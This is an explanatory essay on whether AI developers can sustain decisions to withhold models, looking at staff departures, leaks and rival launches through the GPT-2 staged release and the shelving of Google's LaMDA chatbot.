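# Can AI developers sustain decisions not to deploy? Staff morale, departures, leaks and rival launches

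## What counts as holding back an AI system?

Holding back an AI system means deciding not to put a working system on general release, which would make it available to anyone who signs up, pays or downloads it. The developer may shelve the system, postpone its release, publish a weaker version first or let only a few chosen organisations use it.

A decision to hold back an AI system can fail in several ways. The engineers who built the system can leave and rebuild it elsewhere, someone with a copy can leak it, or a competitor can launch an equivalent, giving the public the technology anyway. The severity of each risk depends on exactly what the developer has held back and what its staff think of the decision.

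### Models, weights and access

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers produce it by showing a neural network (a program made of layers of simple connected units) huge quantities of text, images or audio, and adjusting the strength of the connections between units whenever the network gets something wrong. Each weight is the strength of one connection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

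A model is only part of what most people use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is an OpenAI system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Some systems also include filters that block harmful requests or answers. These filters are separate from the model's weights, so someone who obtains only the weights gets the model without them.

A developer can let people use a model without giving them the model file. Users type into a web page or send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The model runs on the developer's machines, and users receive only the answer. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) explains that this lets the developer track activity, limit the number of requests and cut users off. The researcher Toby Shevlane introduced the term "structured access" for this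 arrangement. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes it as a controlled interface through which the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke permission.

Publishing the weights gives all of that up. Nobody can recall them, and users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further), as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. People do this routinely. The Centre for Future Generations counts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

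Even if a company keeps a model's weights on a server, outsiders with ordinary access to the model's answers can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A company can also withhold the weights but publish material that helps others replicate the model. Solaiman separates the model itself from components of this kind, such as a technical paper on the training process, the training code and the configuration settings.

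### The forms of holding back

Solaiman ranks releases on a scale of six levels, from fully closed, through staged, hosted and API access, to downloadable and fully open. That scale measures how open a system is at a given moment. For the question of whether restraint can last, it is more useful to sort decisions by what the developer does with the finished system:

- Shelving means that nobody outside the company gets to use the system and the company sets no date for a launch. Google's image generator Imagen and the language model Gopher, from its sister company DeepMind, were both fully closed in this way when the companies announced them.
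- Delay means postponing a planned release. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put off the launch of a model with downloadable weights so that staff could run more safety tests. The company released it that August.
- Staged release means publishing smaller or weaker versions first and the full system later, with study in between. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months.
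- Restricted access means letting only chosen outside organisations or researchers use the system, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.
- Internal use means that the developer's own staff work with a system that outsiders cannot get. An experimental OpenAI model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025 was unreleased at the time.

Real cases often combine these. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected users on a hosted API, where the developer can still update or shut down every copy, and adding users as confidence grows. A developer who follows that advice moves gradually from restricted access to general release, and might eventually publish the weights.

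The public record of shelved systems is also bound to be incomplete. Systems at the far end of Solaiman's scale are known only to a small group within the company, so any count of held-back systems includes only those that somebody chose to disclose.

Internal use is an awkward case because the developer withholds the system from everyone else but still benefits from it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, and some never to be released. If a system can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, they argue, using it privately speeds up the next system, and selling access to competitors may be worth less than the head start. Developers also have a legal incentive to keep systems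 internal. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), current rules require little disclosure about internal use, and most duties begin only when a developer releases a system externally. So a company that keeps a model to itself may be showing restraint or pursuing an advantage out of public view, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

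In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman published *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a book about what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. Managers can see from departures that something is wrong, but they learn the reason from complaints. Hirschman expected people to complain less when leaving is easier. Members who are loyal, meaning attached to the organisation, put off leaving and try to repair things first.

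One of his examples is a declining state school. The parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who could have explained what had gone wrong.

For AI staff, the "decline" can be any decision that moves the company away from what they want. An engineer who spent two years on a chatbot may resent seeing it shelved, and a safety researcher may resent seeing it launched. The school example applies to both cases. If a company holds a system back and the people most eager to see it used leave, the remaining staff will be more content with the decision, but those who left are the people best able to rebuild the system. If a company releases a system too soon and its most cautious people leave, it will face less opposition the next time.

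Voice has had legal limits in this industry. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that in 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind posted an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. Some staff speak out only when they leave. CNN (2026) described a wave of such departures, including that of the former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, whose parting warning was "The world is in peril." This pattern does not fit well with Hirschman's original trade-off between exit and voice. He later accepted that the two can reinforce each other, as in East Germany in 1989, when mass emigration led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets.

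Scholars of employment have added another response, neglect. Discontented workers may stay, say nothing and stop trying, partly because managers can mistake criticism for disloyalty. A company that has shelved a project could see a good deal of neglect even if nobody resigns.

Leaking also belongs on the list. An employee who tells a journalist about an unreleased system is using a form of voice, aimed at the public instead of management. An employee who leaks the weights, by contrast, does not need to persuade anyone or resign, and permanently overturns the company's decision. Outside researchers can leak a model too. Solaiman warns that those with permission to download it can pass it to colleagues, and that the developer cannot fully monitor whether they do.

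### Why exit is unusually strong in AI

Very few people know how to build the most advanced AI systems. *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* (Mealha, 2026) estimates that perhaps a few hundred can do it at scale. Eight sources gave Reuters figures ranging from a few dozen to around a thousand, in a report that Gulf Times reprinted. These are guesses by interested parties, but even the highest is tiny for an industry of this size, so a handful of resignations can matter.

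People who leave an AI developer lose access to its computers, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Investors have largely removed this obstacle for the best-known people. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026. By 2 December the company had raised $1.2 billion and had a team of 43 (Dean, *Our Seed Round*, 2026). Thousands of people had applied within a day of the launch, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, was among the investors. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, raised $1.03 billion for a company less than three months old (Bloomberg Government, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026).

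Neither announcement suggests that the founders left because an employer had shelved their work. Mirendil, a smaller company, comes closer. Its two founders left Anthropic in December 2025, and by June 2026 they had raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation, with no product. The Next Web (2026) describes their plan as selling the use of AI to build better AI, which the big developers keep for themselves. Whatever the founders' reasons for leaving, a system or method that a company reserves for internal use is an obvious business opportunity for people who have seen it work.

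Employees who leave take knowledge with them, and security teams can't erase it. Much of it concerns which methods worked, which failed and how to tell the difference early. General skill is hard to distinguish from trade secrets, and companies do go to court over the difference. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and that Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly using internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires.

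Researchers' loyalty to their companies, which in Hirschman's scheme would slow departures, is weak. Axios describes them moving constantly between a few companies for money, but also for computing power, freedom to pursue their own technical approach and influence over what gets built. Shelving a system takes that influence away from the people who built it, and a pay rise may not make up for the loss.

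Easy departures also hurt the new companies. Three members of the founding team at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, left in January 2026 to return to OpenAI, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026). By August a fourth co-founder had left, also reportedly for OpenAI. A spin-off (a firm founded by people who left another in the same industry) may therefore lose its staff before it has rebuilt anything. Likewise, a developer that loses people over a held-back system may later get some of them back.

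### When a decision lasts

It is fairest to judge a decision to hold back by the developer's own stated condition for ending it. The decision lasts if it ends when that condition is met. The condition might be that a set of safety tests is complete, that a safeguard works, or that outside partners have had enough time to repair their software. The decision fails if departures, a leak or a rival's launch end it or make it pointless.

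Under this test, how long a decision lasts matters little. A three-week delay counts as sustained if the promised tests are complete when it ends, but a decision to shelve a system for three years has failed if it ends because a competitor launched. In 2022, for example, Stability AI opened a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. Stability AI had always meant to publish them, so it lost only time for study and preparation, but the decision failed because providing that time was the whole purpose of the staged release.

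Many cases are harder to classify. If a company shelves a system without saying what would change its mind, its decision can only fail the test or remain open. If a company drops a restriction because it wants the revenue, with no leak, departure or rival involved, the case should be counted separately. The hardest cases are those in which a developer declares its own system ready soon after a rival launches. The condition for release may really have been met by then, but companies have little reason to admit that a competitor hurried them. The judgement therefore has to rest on timing and on any documents or testimony that come out later.

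### Safety and other reasons

Danger is only one reason for holding back an AI system. A company may fear embarrassment, find the system too expensive to run for millions of users, or think it is not good enough yet. It may also want to keep its methods from competitors. These reasons overlap. For example, a chatbot that confidently gives bad medical advice is a safety problem, a threat to the company's reputation and a poor product.

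Staff may well react differently to each reason for holding back a system. If it makes too many mistakes, engineers can work on fixing them and expect a launch afterwards. If the obstacle is cost, they can wait for cheaper computing or look for a richer employer. If the reason is safety, they have to accept that their own work could do harm. Some AI researchers already believed this when they joined their companies, while others think the danger is exaggerated, so the same announcement could make one team more loyal and another less so. Reputation is probably the hardest reason for builders to accept, because they give up credit for their work to protect the company's name. It also constrains a spin-off least, since a new firm has no reputation to protect.

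The reason for withholding a system also affects how much a rival's launch weakens the case for waiting. If a developer withholds a system as dangerous and a competitor releases one just like it, the public faces the danger anyway and waiting loses much of its purpose. If the developer was waiting because its system gave poor answers, the competitor's launch doesn't improve them, although it may greatly increase the pressure to release the system anyway.

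## What did the staged release of GPT-2 achieve?

GPT-2 is the best-known early case of a developer withholding a finished model because it might be dangerous. OpenAI announced the language model on 14 February 2019. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and the model could continue almost any opening a user typed. OpenAI estimated that about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on subjects often discussed online, such as Brexit. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

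### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI's February 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, lists the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training code and the dataset. It published a technical paper and a smaller model with 124 million parameters.

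OpenAI did not expect withholding the full model to stop others from building similar ones for long. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that the decision might be wrong, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. It did not state any conditions for releasing the full model.

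The idea of releasing GPT-2 in stages came later, in May, when OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters, adopted the term "staged release", and began sharing the two larger versions with selected partners in AI and security. One factor in the decision was how soon others were likely to build an equivalent model. OpenAI thought many groups could already train one as capable as the 355M version, so withholding it would have protected very little.

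The 774M version followed in August. By then four universities were studying the models for OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. However, a person had first picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M version changed its mind.

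In November OpenAI released the full model, reporting that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceding that it could not know of every threat. The Cornell team had also asked people to score the credibility of text from each size of model out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the 774M version 6.72 and the 355M version 6.07. OpenAI took the small increase from the 774M version to the full model as a reason to go ahead. Staged release is supposed to work this way, though the larger increase on this measure had come with the 774M version, which was already public.

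The nine-month staged release produced a better understanding of the risks but no safeguard that met OpenAI's own standard. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's output, and OpenAI said this was not good enough to use alone.

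### Who followed OpenAI's example?

A few other groups also withheld their larger models. In May 2019 Hugging Face published a chatbot based on GPT-2 but decided not to release the large version of the model. The same month, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington announced GROVER, a model similar to GPT-2 that could write and detect fake news, and withheld its largest versions. In August the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, which it called "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions" of GROVER and GPT-2.

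AI21's explanation suggests a modest kind of restraint, in which a developer publishes no model larger than those already public. This can slow a release without an agreement between developers, but the limit rises as soon as one group exceeds it. Nvidia trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters that August, and by November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2.

In June 2019, Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money copying the full GPT-2 model, with free computing from Google. He had already published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 355M version. He said he would release the full-size copy on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

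Leahy then talked to OpenAI's staff for an hour and, by his own account, still leaned towards publishing. A conversation with Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed his mind. He was persuaded by the argument that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers would need to be used to respecting each other's safety concerns, including mistaken ones. This argument had little to do with GPT-2 itself. Leahy withheld the model, though he kept most of his objections to OpenAI's policy.

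Leahy's restraint matters less than it might seem, because his copy of GPT-2 was poor. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, his model scored 109 and GPT-2 scored 8.6, where lower is better. In *Addendum*, a follow-up post, he doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. But he also thought the faults were easy to fix and chose not to fix them for the time being, so he did give something up by holding back.

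### The copy from Brown University

OpenAI said in its August post that nobody had yet released a full-size model, although it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put a 1.5-billion-parameter copy online for anyone to download.

The students who copied GPT-2 had no previous experience with language models. *OpenGPT-2* estimated that training the model from scratch would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, and Google provided the computers. Much of what else the students needed came from material that cautious developers had published. OpenAI's paper explained that it had collected its training text by following links that Reddit users had upvoted, so the students collected a similar set. They used a tool that OpenAI had released alongside the small models to convert the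 text into a form the model could read. They adapted their training program from the code for GROVER, whose developers had withheld their own largest models. The students' copy performed about as well as the original on most of the standard tests they tried.

Gokaslan and Cohen gave several reasons for publishing. OpenAI's delay depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and they had shown that it wasn't. Since many others could also copy it, withholding one more copy would protect nobody. They also wanted other researchers to be able to build on the model. They argued that large language models were the best available tools for detecting text written by such models, so the delay was making detection harder. Cohen repeated this point in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), saying that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures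 more than it slowed replication.

OpenAI came to accept part of this argument, since it gave better detection as a reason for releasing the full model in November. It also benefited indirectly from the students' work, because it built its detector on RoBERTa, a Facebook language model that was developed with the students' dataset, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). People downloaded the dataset about 1.2 million times in February 2023.

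Gokaslan and Cohen had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success. Leahy, who had announced a date for his release, got an hour with OpenAI's staff and eventually held back. Two cases are weak evidence that such conversations change decisions, and the two students might well have published whatever anyone told them. Still, talking to likely copiers takes little effort for a developer that wants more time.

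Leading systems now cost far too much for students to copy, so when a company withholds one, the rivals that matter are mostly other companies.

### From Leahy's copy to EleutherAI

In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on the chat platform Discord and wanted to build an open version of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. Leahy told VentureBeat that it began as "something of a joke". According to EleutherAI's history of its first year (2021), the volunteers started with the Google computing resources Leahy still had from his GPT-2 project. They released their first large models in 2021.

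EleutherAI's founders felt that the non-release of models like GPT-3 "stifled innovation", especially research into the models' limits and biases, according to a written statement to the US Senate by Stella Biderman, who later led the group. Withholding a model can therefore create a competitor even if nobody leaves the company. The founders did not need to have worked at OpenAI, because its papers gave them enough to start with.

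Leahy's change of course was more consistent with his 2019 position than it seems. In 2019 he had held back for the sake of future, more dangerous systems. EleutherAI's *Why Release A Large Language Model?* argued that GPT-3 was not such a system and that outsiders needed models of its size for safety research. It also argued that nearly all the harm had come from publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed well-funded groups that the method worked. The group said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do. It disagreed with OpenAI largely about which models to withhold and who should decide.

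### Morale inside OpenAI

No one is reported to have left OpenAI because of the delay, but there was discontent. The journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 260 people, told Big Think that GPT-2 led to the first clash between two camps at the company, which she calls the "doomers" and the "boomers". The doomers feared catastrophe from advanced AI and drove the decision to withhold the model. The boomers wanted to push ahead and were upset at taking public criticism for a precaution they had never believed in. Hao says both camps shifted a little after the backlash, partly because an open copy of GPT-2 had appeared and done no great harm.

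This account dates from years later, and it doesn't show how many people were upset or how badly. But it suggests that staff who disagree with a decision to hold back may also have to put up with outsiders mocking them for it.

The unhappy staff probably stayed for several reasons. The people who built GPT-2 got credit immediately, because OpenAI published the paper, named them in the announcement and attracted enormous attention. From May they could also see OpenAI releasing smaller versions and preparing larger ones. Engineers get neither benefit when a company shelves their project in secret. OpenAI had also warned staff in its 2018 charter, a statement of principles, that safety concerns would probably reduce what it published, and it quoted that passage in the February announcement. According to The Next Web's (2020) summary of Hao's 2020 reporting, the company also tied pay to the charter.

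Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, but they probably didn't leave out of frustration with the delay, since all three had signed the February announcement of it.

### A publicity stunt or a rehearsal?

Many AI researchers thought that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) gives a fuller version of this theory, in which news outlets were more likely to cover the research if they could present it as dangerous, and the coverage would make OpenAI's safety work look more valuable.

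There is some evidence for this. OpenAI gave selected news outlets access to a demonstration while denying most researchers access to the model, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. The February and November posts both end with an invitation to apply for jobs. OpenAI would also soon need a lot of money. It set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and had raised $1 billion from Microsoft by August.

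OpenAI said it was practising for riskier models. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". By this reasoning, the exercise could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 posed little or no danger, which also makes the claim hard to refute.

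Publicity does not explain the nine months of work that followed OpenAI's February announcement. The company recruited four universities, drafted a legal agreement for sharing models, published a detector and reported findings that complicated its own case for release. A publicity stunt would have needed none of this. OpenAI's charter had also warned, almost a year before the announcement, that the company expected to publish less. Publicity was still probably a welcome benefit, and may have influenced how OpenAI presented GPT-2.

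The staged release of GPT-2 started a serious argument about publication norms, meaning shared expectations about when researchers should withhold their work. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the delay on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make. The Partnership on AI, an industry and research association to which OpenAI belongs, co-hosted a dinner on the subject and began a joint project with the company. Georgetown University's CSET, a technology policy centre, judged the discussion a step in the right direction but noted that researchers agreed on no firm norms that year. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, gave perhaps the fairest verdict at the time. She thought the staged release did little for GPT-2, because the model was so easy to copy, but might make later developers see staging a release as an option.

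The staged release of GPT-2 influenced later proposals. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that outside auditors examine models during a staged release. It also warned that when the developer chooses its own partners, as OpenAI did, they may fear losing access if they report something unflattering. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access.

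In a 2025 post on safety, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution", which it attributed to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had signed the original announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly. He said that nobody had based the decision on that belief, and that the gradual release, with lessons shared at each step, had been an early form of the company's current approach. Brundage also worried that OpenAI was now treating concerns as alarmist unless someone could prove imminent danger, according to Nolan.

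### Did the decision last?

In February OpenAI set no condition for releasing the full model, so the fairest starting point for judging its decision is August, when it said it would publish in a few months unless partners' findings or misuse gave it reason to stop. It kept to that plan. Nobody leaked the weights, no departure forced an early release, and OpenAI did not speed up when other developers produced larger models.

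The protection ended before the staged release did. Once the Brown students had published their copy in August, anyone could download a model of that size and roughly that quality. OpenAI's delay gave about six months of protection, which is close to the lead over imitators that, according to EleutherAI, OpenAI estimated for such models. For the remaining two months or so, withholding the original made almost no difference to a determined spammer. OpenAI more or less accepted this in November, when it explained that it had stuck to the plan, despite the larger models already available, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

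It is much harder to say whether those six months prevented any harm. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, because the students' copy had been public for more than two months by November and OpenAI still found no strong evidence of misuse. In 2024, Clark compared the problem to timing a financial market, where a person can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20.

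## Why did the builders of Google's chatbot leave?

Google had a working chatbot more than two years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not put it on general release. Two of the engineers who built it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, which offered chatbots to the public. Their departure is probably the clearest public example of a developer losing staff because it held back their work.

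Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, which Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. De Freitas and Shazeer declined interviews, so the article relies heavily on unnamed people who heard their remarks or knew about the discussions.

### From Meena to LaMDA

De Freitas was working on YouTube at Google when he started a side project in about 2018 to build a chatbot that imitated human conversation more closely than any earlier program. He and other researchers refined it for years without publicity, under the name Meena. Google first described Meena in a 2020 research paper, reporting that the team had trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

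The team wanted to release Meena, if only in a limited form like OpenAI's early versions of GPT-2. Google's leaders refused. According to Gaurav Nemade, Meena's first product manager, they said the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had announced the seven AI principles in 2018, the year of a staff revolt over Google's work on a military drone project.

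Shazeer then joined the team. He had first come to Google in 2000 and had co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and most other modern language models. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications.

De Freitas and Shazeer tried several ways of getting LaMDA to users. They asked Google to give outside researchers access. From 2020 they also looked for ways to build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and the Assistant team ran experiments in which LaMDA answered users' questions. Later the pair asked for a public demo, but executives refused.

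In May 2021 Pichai showed LaMDA at Google's annual conference, in two prerecorded conversations. It answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto in one and as a paper aeroplane in the other. Researchers had prepared the conversations only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai.

By then the two engineers had spent about a year asking Google to release the chatbot, and they began preparing to leave. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it. They left late that year and incorporated their company, Character.AI, in November. Its software came out in 2022 and let users create and talk to chatbots that played roles such as Socrates or a psychologist.

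### Safety, fairness and bad publicity

Google told the Journal that LaMDA had been interesting work, but that a research prototype is far from a product people can safely use every day. It also said that many reviews over the years had blocked a wider release of the chatbot for various reasons.

Nemade later gave a blunter explanation. Kantrowitz reports in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that Nemade thought the main obstacles were fear of bad publicity and the memory of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and quickly withdrew after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. "PR always top of mind for leaders," Nemade said. This doesn't contradict what he told the Journal, since managers may have cited the AI principles, and believed in them, while worrying mostly about bad publicity.

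Google had a lot to lose, because search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Public disputes about AI had also already damaged the company. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, said Google had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and said the research wasn't rigorous enough.

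Google faced another dispute in 2022, after De Freitas and Shazeer had left. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that LaMDA was sentient and published conversations with it. Google said his concerns had no merit and fired him for breaking its employment and data-security policies. Lemoine said the company had been considering releasing LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, but dropped the idea when his conclusions began to cause controversy internally.

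If Nemade is right, Google was asking its engineers to give up a launch to protect its reputation, and it seems to have given them no target to meet. Google measured LaMDA's safety and accuracy and reported improvements in both, but there is no sign that it told the team what score would be good enough. Without such a threshold, engineers can do little to resolve a chief executive's general unease.

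The prospect of a release may help explain why GPT-2 caused grumbling at OpenAI but no known resignations, while two of Google's best engineers left over LaMDA. Both teams got public credit, LaMDA's from the Meena paper and Google's biggest event of the year, but only GPT-2's developers had a release to look forward to. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that publishing a paper does little to keep people who want the public to use what they made.

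### Who else was frustrated?

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and then worked at Google, gives a similar reason for leaving. "We got frustrated at Google because we couldn't launch LaMDA," he said in a podcast interview covered in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. He said he decided to raise the money elsewhere. His new company, Inflection AI, raised $1.5 billion and built a cluster of 22,000 specialised chips.

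Suleyman's account could overstate support for launching LaMDA, because he now runs Microsoft's AI business and was speaking after ChatGPT had proved that people wanted such a product. Even so, he estimated that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" who thought LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine the search business. The other half saw it as the future of search.

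The estimate is rough, but a split like this would explain why Google could hold LaMDA back for so long without a mass walkout, since many employees agreed with the decision. But the employees who disagreed most strongly included people who knew how to build a similar chatbot.

### Would they have left anyway?

Frustration over LaMDA is the best-supported explanation for the 2021 departures. De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues at the time that they were frustrated that they couldn't release their chatbot to the public. Shazeer said nearly the same thing publicly in a video interview posted in January 2023, explaining that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup." The order of events also fits this explanation, since they first argued for a release inside the company, as Hirschman would expect of loyal employees, and left when even the chief executive would not promise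 one.

Money could have played a part, since the founders of a successful company can become far richer than senior engineers. But the fortune Shazeer eventually made is poor evidence of what he wanted in 2021, before ChatGPT set off the investment boom. Character.AI still had no revenue in March 2023, when investors valued it at more than $1 billion, as Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Fortune (2026) lists shares in OpenAI and Anthropic among the things now drawing people away from Google, but it describes the job market five years after Shazeer left.

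Bureaucracy is a more serious rival explanation. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, reports a common but unconfirmed belief that Shazeer wrote an anonymous memo before he first left Google. The memo, which later leaked, criticised the company as too bureaucratic, slow and averse to risk. Even if Shazeer did write it, the complaint is hard to separate from the shelving of LaMDA, because to the people who built the chatbot, repeated reviews that never lead to a release are a clear example of bureaucracy.

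A firm release date might have kept the builders at Google if their problem was the delay to LaMDA, but if their problem was Google itself, they would probably have left over the next delay. Pichai never offered a date, so nobody can know which it was.

The wish to found a company seems the weakest alternative explanation. Shazeer told the investment firm a16z, "I just wanted to move, push technology forward," according to Hilotin's *Noam Shazeer*. That sounds more like impatience than a desire to run a business. Someone who mainly wanted to be a founder would also have had little reason to spend a year lobbying his employer, and both men were employees again in less than three years.

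Shazeer left Google a second time in June 2026, to join OpenAI. He had been helping to lead Gemini, a family of models that Google releases to the public, so he is unlikely to have left over a withheld chatbot. He has not said publicly why he left. Kahn doubts that the reason was money and says current and former employees still describe Google as bureaucratic and highly averse to risk. Perhaps Shazeer would have tired of Google in the early 2020s whatever happened to LaMDA, and the refusals mainly affected when he left and what he built next, though both matter a great deal to a company trying to hold a system back.

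### ChatGPT and the launch of Bard

Google held back its chatbot for more than a year after De Freitas and Shazeer left, then changed course within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Their departure did not make Google release the chatbot, and neither, as far as anyone has reported, did the arrival of Character.AI.

In December 2022 Google was reportedly in a "code red", with Pichai reassigning departments to work on AI. On 6 February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on the technology that De Freitas and Shazeer had worked on. Google said it was testing Bard inside and outside the company and hoped to release it widely within weeks. The next day, Microsoft presented a version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology.

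Both companies' previews contained factual errors. Microsoft soon had to limit the length of Bing conversations after users reported disturbing exchanges. Google's chatbots had similar weaknesses, and people who had used tools based on LaMDA said the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist.

Google said that it often reconsiders its conditions for releasing products, and that because there was so much excitement, it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect. For years it had told the team that the chatbot was not safe and fair enough to release. Google's explanation is about as close as a company is likely to come to admitting that a competitor changed its standards.

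LaMDA might have met Google's original standard in 2023 anyway. Google had been improving it throughout, and had been demonstrating search tools based on this kind of technology internally since early 2022. The announcement of Bard was rushed, but the technology behind it was several years old, and Google began with testers before opening Bard to everyone.

Nemade is convinced that Google would have kept holding the technology back if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. He had stopped working on the chatbot in 2020, so this is an informed guess, but the cancelled plan for May 2022 supports it. Without ChatGPT, Google might well have postponed the launch again after the next awkward news story.

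Google's decision therefore failed because a rival launched. The departures did separate damage by giving the public a similar product while Google still refused to release its own, and by leaving the company without two of its leading chatbot builders when it suddenly needed to catch up.

### The return to Google

In August 2024 Google hired both men back. Reuters' *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO* reports that Google also hired some of Character.AI's research team and took a non-exclusive licence to its language models. According to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees went with the founders.

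Neither company disclosed the price. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* puts it at $2.7 billion, the most widely reported figure, while Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) says only that Google paid more than $2 billion. Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the funding round that valued Character.AI at $1 billion. That implies a value of about $2.5 billion for the whole company, which is consistent with both reports.

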